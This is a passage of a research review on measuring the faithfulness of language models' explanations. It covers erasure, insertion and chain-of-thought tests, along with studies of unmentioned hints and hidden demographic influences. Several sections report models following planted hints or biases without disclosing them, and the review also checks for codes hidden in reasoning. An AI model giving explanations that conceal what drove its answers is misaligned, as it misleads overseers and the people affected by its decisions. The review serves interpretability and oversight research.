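Braun and Kunz (2024), in *A Hypothesis-Driven Framework for the Analysis of Self-Rationalising Models*, started from a possible account of how GPT-3.5 reaches its answers on e-SNLI. They proposed that it compares phrases from the premise with phrases from the hypothesis, decides how each pair is related, and combines these decisions by fixed rules. The label is contradiction if any pair conflicts, entailment if every phrase in the hypothesis follows from something in the premise, and neutral otherwise.

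GPT-3.5's explanations suggest roughly this process. Three raters read 100 of them and found that 84.2% related a phrase in one sentence to a phrase in the other, as in "child does not imply daughter."

Braun and Kunz then built a system that works this way. It picks out the subject, verb, object, location and clothing in each sentence, uses small neural networks to classify the pairs, applies the rules, and prints an explanation of the result. Given a woman sitting on the grass among dogs and the hypothesis that she is on the couch with them, it printed "Grass is not the same as couch."

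If GPT-3.5 worked as the hypothesis says, a good version of this system should usually give the same label as GPT-3.5. One version, which compared every type of phrase with every other, did so 46.8% of the time. A smaller version, which left out unlikely comparisons such as the subject of one sentence with the object of the other, did so 55.6% of the time.

Braun and Kunz suggest that the match may be poor either because GPT-3.5 does not solve the task this way or because their system implements the idea badly. The second reason is hard to dismiss, because the raters judged only 27.4% of the smaller system's explanations factually correct, compared with 86.3% of GPT-3.5's. The smaller system also did better than the larger one, although both followed the same hypothesis, so a third version might come closer. The mismatch is therefore weak evidence that GPT-3.5's explanations are unfaithful.

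## How faithfulness and plausibility are measured

Jacovi and Goldberg's graded standard requires a way to measure how faithful an explanation is. Researchers have no readable record of a neural network's reasoning to compare with an explanation, so they test what should follow if the explanation is faithful, such as whether deleting the words cited in it affects the answer. Plausibility is easier to measure because it depends on what people think, although the usual scores can still be misleading.

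### Scoring plausibility

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, brought together seven datasets in which people had highlighted the evidence for the correct answer, and proposed standard scores for comparing systems on them. Some of these scores count the words that both the system and the person selected. Suppose a person highlights "terrible" in "The acting was terrible" and the system highlights "acting was terrible". The system found every word the person chose, so its recall is 1. Only one of its three words is right, so its precision is 1/3. The F1 score combines the two:

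F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.5

A looser score counts a highlight as a match if the shared words make up more than half of all the words either party selected. Here they make up a third, so the system gets no credit.

Both scores use one reference highlight as the standard, but people disagree about what to highlight. When members of DeYoung's team re-annotated 100 CoS-E questions, their highlights had an average F1 of 0.654 against the existing ones. A system that scored 0.65 would be about as close to the reference as another person, so a perfect score of 1 is the wrong benchmark.

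The annotation rules can also distort the reference. When the label was neutral, e-SNLI's workers could highlight words only in the hypothesis. For the swing pair, the worker's written explanation mentions "child," "woman," "daughter" and "mother," but a system that highlighted all four would lose precision for "child" and "woman" because they are in the premise.

On subjective tasks, a single reference explanation can exclude a reasonable view. Herrewijnen and colleagues give the example of hate speech, where annotators with different backgrounds may give the same post different labels and reasons. They recommend accepting several valid explanations and having subject experts check the scoring.

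Human ratings need no reference, but they vary with the rater's expertise. Herrewijnen and colleagues add that language models tend to agree with their users and flatter them, so raters may approve an explanation because it repeats what they already believe. They want researchers to take each rater's expertise into account. A high rating from laypeople may show only that the explanation reads well.

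### Erasing the highlighted words

DeYoung and colleagues proposed two further scores for faithfulness. Let m(x) be the probability that the model gives its chosen label after reading the text x, and let r be the highlighted words:

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

A faithful highlight should have high comprehensiveness, because removing it should make the model less confident. Its sufficiency score should be low, because the score measures how much confidence the model loses when it reads only the highlight. Suppose a review classifier gives these probabilities:

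| Text the model reads | Probability of "negative" |
|---|---|
| The acting was terrible | 0.90 |
| The acting was | 0.55 |
| terrible | 0.85 |
| The was terrible | 0.88 |
| acting | 0.50 |

The highlight "terrible" has a comprehensiveness of 0.90 − 0.55 = 0.35 and a sufficiency of 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05. The highlight "acting" scores 0.02 and 0.40, so it does worse on both.

A system could do well on both by highlighting the entire text. For systems that give every word an importance score, DeYoung and colleagues prevent this by fixing the length of the highlight. They either keep as many top-scoring words as people highlighted on average, or average the results for the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words.

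Good scores show that the model's confidence depends on the highlighted words and that those words are nearly enough by themselves, but not how the model used them. A low comprehensiveness score is also ambiguous. Removing "terrible" from "terrible acting and an awful plot" might barely lower the probability, either because "terrible" had no influence or because the highlight left out "awful".

Erasure also produces fragments such as "The was terrible", and the model may lose confidence because the text is strange. DeYoung and colleagues therefore reported results for a random ranking of the words as a comparison. On film reviews, average comprehensiveness was 0.058 for the random ranking, 0.129 for attention weights and 0.187 for LIME. But attention ranked the words people had highlighted higher than LIME did, scoring 0.417 against 0.280 on a scale that runs to 1, so a developer choosing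 between them by agreement with people would have picked attention despite its lower comprehensiveness.

DeYoung and colleagues did not apply the two faithfulness scores to pipelines, which they considered inherently faithful. The sufficiency score would not have detected a Trojan explanation anyway, because the code hidden in it is sufficient to predict the label.

### Inserting a word

Erasure is hard to apply to free-text rationales, which often contain words that are not in the input. In *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023) instead trained a second network, called an editor, to insert words into the input that change the tested model's answer. If the new explanation mentions none of the inserted words, the test counts it as unfaithful.

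In one example, the premise describes a man in a black suit playing with a symphony, and the hypothesis is "A tall person in a suit." The model answered neutral and explained that not all men are tall. When the editor changed the hypothesis to "A tall person in a blue suit", the model switched to contradiction. Its explanation was "A man is not a tall person", which does not mention the color.

They applied the test to systems built from T5-Base, using both the editor and randomly chosen adjectives and adverbs. On CoS-E, the insertions changed one system's answer on 67.45% of questions. In 87.54% of those cases, they found an explanation that left out the inserted words, so the system failed the test on 59.04% of all questions.

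That last figure counts a question as a failure if any of the attempted insertions produced an unfaithful explanation, so it does not measure how often the system's ordinary explanations are unfaithful. Atanasova and colleagues note that trying more insertions could raise it. The test also assumes that the inserted word caused the change directly. If the word instead made the model rely on a different part of the input, an explanation that cited that part would be correct but would fail the test. Atanasova and colleagues expect such cases to be rare but did not check.

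The second test builds a new input from the model's explanation and checks whether the model gives the same answer. In one example, a model answered neutral for a premise and hypothesis and explained, "Just because people are talking does not mean they are having a chat." The test then made "People are talking" the premise and "They are having a chat" the hypothesis. The model answered entailment, so the stated reason was not sufficient for its original answer.

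This test works only when a researcher can extract an input from the explanation. On e-SNLI, Atanasova and colleagues used common sentence patterns to extract parts of the explanations and kept only those with a subject and a verb. They could test fewer than half of the explanations, and the test would skip "Child does not imply daughter" because neither noun has a verb of its own. They found no way to build such inputs for CoS-E.

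### Counting how much the answer moved

A model can pass the insertion test by copying its entire input into every explanation, because the copy always includes the inserted word. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024) point out this flaw in *The Probabilities Also Matter*, and also note that the original test counts an insertion as important only if it changes the top answer. An insertion that raises a label's probability from 49% to 51% can therefore count, while one that raises it from 1% to 49% does not.

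They measure the size of the change by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the changes in the labels' probabilities:

TVD = ½ Σ |P(label before) − P(label after)|

Suppose an insertion changes the probabilities of entailment, neutral and contradiction from 0.10, 0.80 and 0.10 to 0.05, 0.15 and 0.80. The changes are 0.05, 0.65 and 0.70, so the distance is 0.70. The corrected score is the correlation between this distance and whether the explanation mentions the inserted word, calculated over many insertions. It ranges from −1 to 1.

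Suppose four insertions have distances of 0.7, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1. If the explanations mention only the first two, the correlation is 0.96. If they mention only the first and third, it falls to 0.19. Copying the input no longer helps, because an explanation that mentions every insertion gives no information about which ones mattered.

The correction reversed which dataset's explanations looked more faithful. With the largest Llama 2 model, the original test found 29.3% of explanations unfaithful on e-SNLI and 24.1% on ECQA. The corrected test gave a correlation of 0.411 on e-SNLI but only 0.083 on ECQA, where explanations repeated much of the input. Siegel and colleagues had shown the model example explanations written by people, and ECQA's examples are long, so its low score may partly reflect the style the model was imitating.

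*Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) still uses the yes-or-no version to compare methods of generating explanations, with 20 insertions per input. Under that test, a method could look more faithful only because it produced longer explanations.

The correlation also doesn't account for how a word is used in an explanation. Siegel and colleagues acknowledge that an illogical explanation would score well if it mentioned the right words, and that their test would miss synonyms. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) tests concepts instead of words. It changes a concept's value in a question, such as the patient's age in a medical question, measures the effect on the model's answers, and compares that effect with how often the explanations imply that the concept mattered.

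Changing one concept at a time can produce impossible cases. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* applied this method to breast cancer data, and some of the edited records were medically inconsistent. The paper also argues that such edits cannot test whether an explanation describes how several factors work together.

### Interfering with the chain of thought

When a model writes its reasoning before its answer, a researcher can change the reasoning and see whether the answer follows. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, did this in four ways, mostly with a model of 175 billion parameters and eight sets of multiple-choice questions:

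- **Early answering.** They cut the chain of thought off after each sentence and asked for the answer. If the answer is already the same, the remaining steps did not affect it.
- **Adding mistakes.** They put an error into one step and let the model continue from there. If the final answer does not change, the model may be ignoring its own steps.
- **Filler tokens.** They replaced the reasoning with rows of dots. If accuracy improved anyway, the model would be using the extra room for computation that the text does not reveal.
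- **Paraphrasing.** They reworded the reasoning. If accuracy fell, the original wording might have carried a hidden code.

One question stated that 30% of a population own a television and that 24% of those owners have at least four. The model multiplied the two and chose the correct answer, 7.2%. When the mistake inserted into its written steps changed 24% to 20%, the model calculated 6%, which was not among the choices, and picked 4.67%. In this case, the written steps clearly influenced the answer.

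Lanham and colleagues found that the chain of thought changed the final answer more than 60% of the time on a set of algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of science questions. Replacing the chain of thought with dots did not improve accuracy over giving no chain of thought, and paraphrasing the model's reasoning hardly reduced accuracy. They therefore found no sign of hidden computation during the dots or of a code hidden in the wording.

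Some tests of faithfulness delete a model's written reasoning steps or insert a mistake into them, then check whether the answer changes. Each test can rule out one kind of failure, but an unchanged answer doesn't prove that the reasoning is unfaithful, because reasoning written after the model has settled on an answer can still be faithful. A model that recalls 24 ÷ 3 = 8 and then writes out the division will still answer 8 if the steps are deleted, even if it also did the division internally. A model that notices and corrects an inserted mistake will also keep its answer, even though it read its own steps.

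The scores also depend on how much the model needs the chain of thought to reach an answer. On addition problems, the chain of thought changed fewer answers when the problems were easier or the model was larger. A low score may therefore mean that the question was easy, so the score is a poor measure of faithfulness.

Parcalabescu and Frank object that the tests assume the model needs its reasoning to answer correctly, when the reasoning often improved accuracy only slightly. This is fair, but a model can rely on reasoning that doesn't make it more accurate. On a set of logic questions, the chain of thought raised accuracy by only about one percentage point, yet early answering changed more answers there than on any other task except algebra.

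Editing the text has another limit, because the knowledge in a deleted step remains in the model's weights. In 2025, Tutek and colleagues proposed training the model to unlearn the content of a reasoning step and then checking whether its answer changes. A change is evidence that the answer depended on that content, even if the model didn't need the written step. But unlearning can also damage related knowledge, and the test cannot show that the text presents the model's steps in the right order or relation.

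### Predicting the model's answers

Simulatability tests need not edit the input or the reasoning. An observer, who may be a person or another model, guesses the tested model's answers with and without its explanations:

simulatability gain = accuracy with explanations − accuracy without them

Here "accuracy" means agreement with the model's answer, whether or not that answer is correct. Label leakage can inflate the gain.

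In 2020, Hase and colleagues proposed a correction. They first check whether an observer can guess the model's answer from the explanation alone, which they treat as a sign of leakage. They then calculate the gain separately for leaking and non-leaking explanations and average the two results with equal weight.

Suppose 80 of 100 explanations leak the answer. On those 80 cases, the observer guesses 48 answers correctly without the explanations and all 80 with them, a gain of 40 percentage points. On the other 20, the observer guesses 12 correctly without the explanations and 10 with them, a loss of 10 points. The ordinary gain is 30 points, because the total rises from 60 to 90. The corrected gain is the average of the two groups' changes, (40 − 10) / 2 = 15 points.

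A developer can no longer raise the score simply by making more explanations leak the answer. But an explanation that gives a good reason often reveals the answer too, so the leaking group mixes good explanations with empty ones. The correction also gives small groups a large influence on the score. In the example, one more correct guess among the 20 non-leaking cases would raise the final score by 2.5 points.

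*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* avoids much of this problem by testing predictions on a different input. The observer sees a question and the model's answer, then predicts the model's answer to a related question. Because the observer has already seen the first answer, an explanation that repeats it adds nothing. The related questions come from real records that differ in at most two features, such as a patient's age and blood pressure, so they avoid the nonsense that random insertions can create.

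The study also adjusts for how many guesses were already right:

normalized gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise the observer's accuracy from 80% to 86%, they correct 6 of every 20 wrong guesses, so the normalized gain is 0.30. A score of 1 does not guarantee faithfulness, although the study describes it as "perfectly faithful". If older patients usually have higher blood pressure, an explanation that cites age could predict the decisions of a model that uses only blood pressure. Including patients who don't fit this pattern, such as young patients with high blood pressure, would expose the error, so the result depends on which questions the researchers choose.

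The gain also depends on the observer. A completely accurate description of the network's weights would produce no gain if the observer could not use it. A true explanation can also omit a fact the observer needs for the next question. In one example, a model answers that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because the hummingbird weighs 2 grams and the pea weighs 1. To predict whether the model would answer that a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, the observer would also need to know what weight the model assigns to a dollar bill.

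### Faithfulness or self-consistency

Parcalabescu and Frank classify such tests, including their own CC-SHAP, as measures of self-consistency because the tests do not reveal the computation behind a model's outputs. They consider self-consistency necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness.

To compare what each input word contributed to the answer and to the explanation, CC-SHAP first gives the word a Shapley value φ, which is the average change in the output when the word joins different combinations of the other words. It then converts the values to shares:

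share of word j = φⱼ / Σᵢ |φᵢ|

If three words have values of 0.6, 0.3 and −0.1, those are also their shares, because the absolute values add up to 1. For an explanation, CC-SHAP averages each input word's shares over all the words the model wrote. The final score is the cosine similarity between the shares for the answer and those for the explanation. It is 1 when the two sets are in the same proportions and 0 when they are unrelated.

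Passing a test cannot certify that an explanation is faithful, but the tests are still useful. If inserting "blue" into the input changes an answer and the explanation never mentions the color, the explanation has probably left out something that mattered. The tests are therefore better at detecting unfaithful explanations than at measuring how faithful an explanation is. Looking inside the network would not automatically settle the question either. Parcalabescu and Frank note that nobody knows how similar the computations behind an answer and its explanation would have to be for the explanation to count as faithful.

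They also ran the existing faithfulness tests on the same models and questions for the first time. The table shows the percentage of explanations for 100 e-SNLI examples that passed each test.

| Test | LLaMA 2 (7B) | Falcon (7B) | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting words | 65 | 12 | 58 |
| Early answering | 53 | 1 | 0 |
| Adding mistakes | 58 | 5 | 0 |
| Filler tokens | 57 | 0 | 0 |
| Paraphrasing | 47 | 99 | 100 |

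GPT-2 mostly gave the same answer however the researchers altered its reasoning. This looks perfect in the paraphrasing test, where the answer should stay the same, but very poor in the tests where it should change. Some disagreement between the tests is reasonable because they are designed to detect different faults, but a score of 100% on one test isn't enough to show that a model's reasoning is faithful.

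When Parcalabescu and Frank repeated the tests three times on one task, the older tests gave noticeably different results because the models wrote different explanations each time. CC-SHAP was much more stable, which makes it easier to use but does not show that it measures faithfulness.

### Random variation, prompts and stored knowledge

Herrewijnen and colleagues think tests that alter the input are unsuitable for large language models, and they give a reason why each of Jacovi and Goldberg's three assumptions fails.

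They object to the model assumption because the same model can give different answers and explanations for the same input. A researcher who runs a test only once may mistake this variation for an effect of the edit. Repeating the test or comparing probabilities instead of single answers would help, so the objection does not rule the tests out.

Critics of the prediction assumption cite evidence that small changes in spacing, capitalization or punctuation can alter an answer. Even asking for an explanation can affect a model's accuracy. So when an inserted word changes an answer, the cause may be the disturbance to the prompt rather than the word's meaning. Researchers could compare the insertion with changes that should make no difference, such as removing a comma. If those change the answer just as often, the model is unstable, and it would be unhelpful to fault the explanation for omitting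 the inserted word.

The linearity objection concerns stored knowledge. A model may still label a review negative after a researcher removes every word that expresses an opinion, including "terrible", perhaps because it can infer the verdict from what it already knows. Erasure would then suggest that "terrible" did not matter. Herrewijnen and colleagues concede that this could also be evidence against the explanation, since the model did not need the word it cited. The test cannot distinguish a model that never used "terrible" from one that used it but could have reached the same answer without it.

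Edited inputs can sound unnatural and cause a model to refuse to answer. If a language model writes the edits, they may contain patterns that the tested model recognizes, which could let it pass the test for the wrong reasons. Real records like those used in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* reduce both problems, but they exist only for some tasks.

### Tests with a known answer

The constructed model's explanation of the swing pair was easy to recognize as unfaithful because we knew how the model was built. In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) create a similar advantage with real language models by editing the knowledge stored in them.

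For the question "Is Rihanna a singer?", they make one copy of a model treat her as a researcher and another treat her as a lawyer. Both copies should answer no. The explanation "Rihanna is a researcher" should then be faithful to the first copy and unfaithful to the second. A good test should score it above "Rihanna is a lawyer" when it examines the first copy. Over many such pairs, the test's own grade is:

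diagnosticity = pairs in which the faithful explanation scores higher / all pairs

If a test gets 70 of 100 pairs right, its diagnosticity is 0.70. The other tasks use the same idea. In one, the model counts how many of "countertop", "grape" and "kiwifruit" are fruits. The answer is two. If an edit makes the countertop a fruit and the grape a piece of furniture, the answer is still two, but for different reasons.

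Zaman and Srivastava tried seven measures (random word insertion, simulatability, CC-SHAP and the four interventions from Lanham and colleagues) on two models with 7 and 9 billion parameters. All of them often failed to beat a random baseline, but measures with continuous scores did better than those with yes-or-no results. This supports using probabilities, although the formula may account for part of the difference because it counts a tie as a failure, and a yes-or-no test will often give both explanations the same result.

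This is the most direct evidence on whether existing tests can supply Jacovi and Goldberg's grade, and it is discouraging. But the known answer is reliable only if the edit works as intended. In the main experiments, Zaman and Srivastava added the new fact to the prompt without changing the model's weights, so the model might answer no because the prompt contradicts the question in a general way, not because it reasons from "researcher". They also used explanations written to match the edits rather than ones the models had produced, so a measure might perform differently on real self-explanations.

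Researchers are still examining the measures. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* includes another framework for checking the reliability of chain-of-thought tests. To call a system sufficiently faithful, a developer would need a measure that had passed such a check on a similar model and task. Planted facts make the check possible when an answer depends on one or two facts. Planting a known reason would be much harder for a prediction that combines many weak clues, such as whether a defendant will reoffend.

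## Whether language models' explanations match their behaviour

Researchers have tested the explanations of many large language models since 2023, with seemingly conflicting results. Models often fail to mention things that influence their answers, yet their explanations help an observer predict what they will do.

### Hints that go unmentioned

The best-known negative result is from Turpin and colleagues (2023), who added text to prompts to suggest that a particular answer was correct. The text shifted the models' answers, but their chains of thought did not mention it. Chen and colleagues (2025) found the same problem in reasoning models, which are trained to write long chains of thought before answering. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (Mehta, 2026) describes both studies and extends the approach to 11 models.

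Mehta took multiple-choice questions on subjects from physics to law and added to each a hint that pointed to a wrong answer. Some hints were tags marking that answer as verified, and others were statements that a user who is usually correct believed it was right. When told only to think step by step, the models mentioned the hint in 394 of 1,908 trials, or 20.7%. The rate was 2.0% for GPT-5.2 and 48.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

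Mehta also counted trials in which the model ignored the hint and had no need to mention it, so the result does not mean that four out of five explanations were unfaithful. Chen and colleagues counted only cases in which the hint had influenced the answer, as Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*. In one of Mehta's follow-up experiments, models chose the answer that the reliable user supposedly favored in 45.5% of trials and mentioned that hint in 43.6%. These figures don't show how often models followed the hint without mentioning it, because the two sets of trials may largely overlap.

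Mehta then asked the models whether they had noticed any hints, and 99.4% of the replies were affirmative. Mehta concludes that models see hints and choose not to report them. But the original question was still in the conversation, so a model could have first noticed the hint when Mehta asked about it. The replies are also self-explanations, which makes them poor evidence in a study of whether self-explanations are reliable.

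Instructing the models to look for hints and report them raised the reporting rate to 100%, but the models also seemed to report hints in 68.2% of the 220 trials that contained none. The 68.2% figure may be too high because Mehta detected mentions by searching for words such as "hint" and "tag", so a reply that "there are no hints" could have counted as a mention.

Zaman and Srivastava argue that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning a hint. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* raises a different objection, that newer models increasingly resist such hints. A model that never follows a hint cannot fail a hint-based test, even if its explanations on ordinary questions are unfaithful.

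### Checking an explanation by asking again

Madsen and colleagues tested explanations whose claims can be checked. In one example, Llama 2 decides a résumé is not a good fit for a software job. A user then asks for an edit of at most five words that would change the answer to yes, and the model replaces the applicant's biology degree with one in computer science. The researchers submit the edited résumé in a new conversation, where the earlier request cannot affect the answer. The model answers yes, so the explanation passes the test.

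The researchers also asked models to list the words that mattered most or to blank them out. An explanation passed if the model could no longer classify the text without those words. They tested two sizes of Llama 2, two sizes of Falcon, and Mistral on film reviews, two sets of multiple-choice questions and an inference task.

No kind of explanation was reliably faithful across models and tasks. The largest Llama 2 model's edits were consistently faithful only on film reviews, while its word lists were faithful only on the inference task and one set of questions. On film reviews, edits were the most faithful kind for Llama 2, word lists for Mistral, and blanked-out text for the larger Falcon model. Rewording the prompts made little difference to the largest Llama 2 model, so poor prompt wording probably didn't cause its failures.

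Passing the check devised by Madsen and colleagues is weaker evidence of self-knowledge than it might seem. To make a negative review positive, a model can replace "terrible" with "excellent", and almost any competent classifier would then change its answer. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that a model could pass by imitating people well enough at both classifying and editing text. The models they tested are now old, but *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) still relies on their check.

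### Influences that nobody planted

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, looked for unmentioned influences in more realistic decisions. They used 1,336 job applications, 2,500 synthetic loan applications and 1,500 synthetic university applications. The seven models they tested included GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their method has four steps:

1. A language model reads 30 of the applications and suggests factors that might affect the decision, such as the applicant's religion.
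2. For each factor, a language model writes two versions of an application that are meant to differ only in that factor.
3. The tested model decides on both versions and writes out its reasoning.
4. The researchers examine the pairs that received different decisions. The factor is an influence if significantly more decisions changed in one direction than in the other. It is an unmentioned influence if the model cited it in no more than 30% of those cases.

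Claude Sonnet 4 approved one loan application and rejected another that differed only in a sentence about religion. In its reasoning, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem in the rejected application and as outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness in the approved one. Neither response cited religion. Across all 2,500 applications, Claude approved the version with a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed.

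The unmentioned influences in the three tasks changed approval rates by 1.5 to 6 points. All the gender effects favored women, and all the race or ethnicity effects favored minority groups. Both Gemma models also favored loan applications written in a formal tone. Arcuschin and colleagues call these effects biases without implying that they are all unfair, since some might be legitimate reasons that the model did not state.

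In a test where a Gemma model was instructed to favor or disfavor certain applicants, either secretly or openly, the method found 85% of the secret biases and correctly excluded all the open ones. Its main weakness is that an edit meant to change one factor in an application can also change others. An automatic check removed 42% of the suggested factors for this reason, but some flawed edits could have passed.

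The results show that religion influenced Claude's decisions overall, but not that it decided any single case, including the one in the example. The researchers collected one response to each version, and a model can give different answers to the same borderline application, so some pairs would have received different decisions even if religion had no effect.

Grok 4.1 Fast's explanations mentioned demographic factors far more often than those of the other models. It had no unmentioned influences in university admissions, although Arcuschin and colleagues say that the underlying biases were still there. In loan decisions, its explanations sometimes described an applicant's background as irrelevant. The method counts this as a mention, so it would miss an explanation that falsely denied an influence, which is arguably worse than leaving the influence out.

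### Self-reports that change with the wording

Models can also report on their own condition, as in "I'm uncertain". Such reports don't give reasons for an answer, but they too may be plausible without being faithful. In *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, Szeider (2026) had GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 try to submit data to a system that rejected every attempt with a new error. With each action, the model also had to describe its state and rate it from 1 (at ease) to 7 (maximum distress). Szeider uses these terms only to describe the models' output and does not claim that the models feel anything.

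The models could also use a tool described as clearing "strain" and resetting them to a neutral state, but it only returned a message that the reset was complete. Over 283 uses, the distress rating fell by an average of 1.17 points by the next action. In one case, Claude's report changed from "frustrated" with a rating of 5 to "cautiously optimistic" with a rating of 3, although the task was still impossible.

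A neutral tool that checked the system's status had smaller effects. When Szeider kept the soothing description but made the tool's message neutral, the ratings still fell by 1.29 points, so the description alone was enough to lower them. An instruction to ignore such language and rate only the task's progress did not suppress the effect in two of the four models.

These results are a good reason not to use such ratings to measure progress, but they do not show that the ratings are unfaithful. The scale referred to distress, and a person can calm down during a break without getting closer to finishing a task. Szeider accepts that the ratings might accurately track an internal state that the wording can change. Timing may also exaggerate the effect. The tool's description told models to use it when they noticed strain, so they may have used it when their ratings were unusually high and likely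 to fall anyway.

### Predicting a model from its explanation

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* provides the strongest evidence that models' explanations match their behaviour. It measures how well explanations help an observer predict a model's answers to related questions. It covers 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. The questions come from six datasets about people, such as patients, employees and bank customers, and from a set of moral dilemmas about self-driving cars.

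To find real records that differed in at most two features, the researchers first sorted numbers into ranges, so that an age of 43 became "between 40 and 50". For each record, they then chose some similar records with the same correct label and some with a different one, so that an observer could not succeed by assuming that similar people always have the same outcome. Finally, they turned each record into a short description. For the dilemmas, they instead paired scenarios that involved the same kinds of people in different numbers. They used 1,000 pairs from each of the seven sources, or 7,000 in total.

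The observer is another language model, called the predictor, which guesses each answer first without the explanation and then with it. The team averaged the results over five predictors.

Gemma 3 4B had the best result of the 18. Its explanations raised the predictors' accuracy from 70.37% to 81.19%, a gain of 10.8 points out of a possible 29.6, or 36.5% after normalization. The smallest Qwen model had the worst, with a gain of 3.8 points, or 11.0% after normalization. The table covers the ten models with a published rate of highly misleading explanations, which are explanations after which all five predictors guessed wrong. All figures are percentages except the gain, which is in percentage points.

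| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Gain | Normalized gain | Highly misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.73 | 69.51 | 3.78 | 11.03 | 15.1 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.18 | 81.44 | 10.27 | 35.61 | 7.4 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 63.80 | 70.14 | 6.34 | 17.51 | 12.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.01 | 81.14 | 10.12 | 34.92 | 6.2 |
| GPT-5 nano | 69.48 | 79.49 | 10.02 | 32.81 | 8.4 |
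| GPT-5.2 | 72.50 | 82.05 | 9.55 | 34.72 | 7.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 71.98 | 79.49 | 7.51 | 26.80 | 8.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.00 | 81.38 | 7.38 | 28.38 | 6.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.63 | 82.44 | 7.81 | 30.79 | 5.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.62 | 79.68 | 8.06 | 28.38 | 7.8 |

Larger models did not always give more useful explanations. The normalized gain rose with every increase in size among the Qwen models, but Gemma 3 4B did better than the 12B and 27B versions. The GPT, Claude and Gemini models showed no clear trend. Allowing more reasoning before the answer helped Claude Sonnet 4.5 slightly and made no clear difference for GPT-5.2.

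### How much of the gain comes from self-knowledge

Any sensible explanation might help a predictor, even one unrelated to the tested model. To check this, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. For example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that a woman in a junior sales job would leave soon. GPT-5.2's explanation focused on her short time at the company, while Claude's focused on her low pay and junior position given her age and education.

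In the related question, she had a higher degree and had been at the company for three to five years. GPT-5.2 now predicted that she would stay, while Claude still predicted that she would leave. All five predictors guessed each model's answer correctly when given that model's explanation and incorrectly when given the other model's.

On average, however, a model's own explanations helped only slightly more than those from other model families. Its own gave normalized gains of 30.2% to 35.9%, depending on the family, compared with 28.0% to 33.2% for the others, an advantage of 1.7 to 4.3 points. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* treats this difference as evidence that models have privileged knowledge of themselves. The advantage is consistent enough across families to take seriously, but explanations from other families still provided roughly nine-tenths of the benefit. Most of the gain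 therefore does not depend on a model describing itself, perhaps because different models make similar decisions in these cases.

Some of the gain also comes from correcting an error in the predictors, which too often predicted that a small change in the question would change the answer. When the tested model's answer stayed the same, Qwen 3 32B wrongly predicted a change 38.8% of the time without the explanation and 20.4% with it. An explanation could reduce such errors just by making the original answer seem less likely to change. Better predictors gained less from the explanations, with Gemini 3 Flash improving by 4.8 points and Qwen 3 32B by 11.9.

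Other checks support the main result. Explanations still helped when the predictor had not seen the original answer, although the researchers ran this check only on the Qwen family. Random variation in a model's answers explains only part of why the score fell short of 100%. For Qwen 3 32B, the researchers estimated that an ideal predictor would have reached a normalized gain of 77.8%, more than twice the actual 35.6%.

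### Explanations that mislead every predictor

The rate of highly misleading explanations ranged from 5.8% to 15.1%. These figures include some cases in which the explanation may not have caused the wrong prediction, since the predictors might have guessed wrong without it or the model might have answered inconsistently.

Some mismatches are hard to excuse, however. In one dilemma, a self-driving car could continue into a barrier and kill the four men inside it, or swerve and kill four women crossing on a red signal. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that keeping to the current path is generally preferable to swerving. When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve, again killing the men. Claude Opus 4.5 gave similar reasons and made the same switch.

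In another case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a White woman who had never married earned more than $50,000 a year, and its explanation named her executive job as the main factor. It predicted that a Black, divorced woman with the same job earned less than that. The explanation mentioned neither race nor marital status. Because both changed at once, the example does not show which one mattered.

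### Why both results can hold

An explanation can describe most of a model's behavior correctly and still omit the influence that decides a particular case. Suppose an observer predicts a model's decisions on 100 loan applications, getting 70 right without explanations and 82 right with them, because the explanations accurately describe how the model weighs income and debt. The normalized gain is 12/30, or 40%, which is higher than any of the 18 models achieved. Suppose also that religion decided four of the 18 cases the observer still got wrong, and no explanation mentioned it. The gain is still 40%, but those four applicants have not been told the reason for their decisions.

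The influences that Arcuschin and colleagues found are about this rare, since they changed approval rates by at most 6 points. Their rarity may also explain an apparent disagreement about demographic factors. When the models predicted income, their explanations were more likely to mislead if education or occupation changed between the two questions, but no more likely to be highly misleading if race, sex or age changed. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* concludes that most of the unfaithfulness it found reflects difficulty in explaining the relevant factors, not an attempt to hide social bias. But if a characteristic changes few decisions, an explanation that omits it will rarely mislead a predictor, so a small hidden preference would be hard to detect this way.

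Explanations can also fail on an entire subject without the average showing it. Across the 18 models, the normalized gain was 42.8% on diabetes questions but only 6.0% on the moral dilemmas. Gemma 3 12B had an overall gain of 33.7%, but its gain on the dilemmas was −30.4%, so its explanations made the predictions there less accurate. Its overall score is therefore not a good reason to trust its explanations of moral choices.

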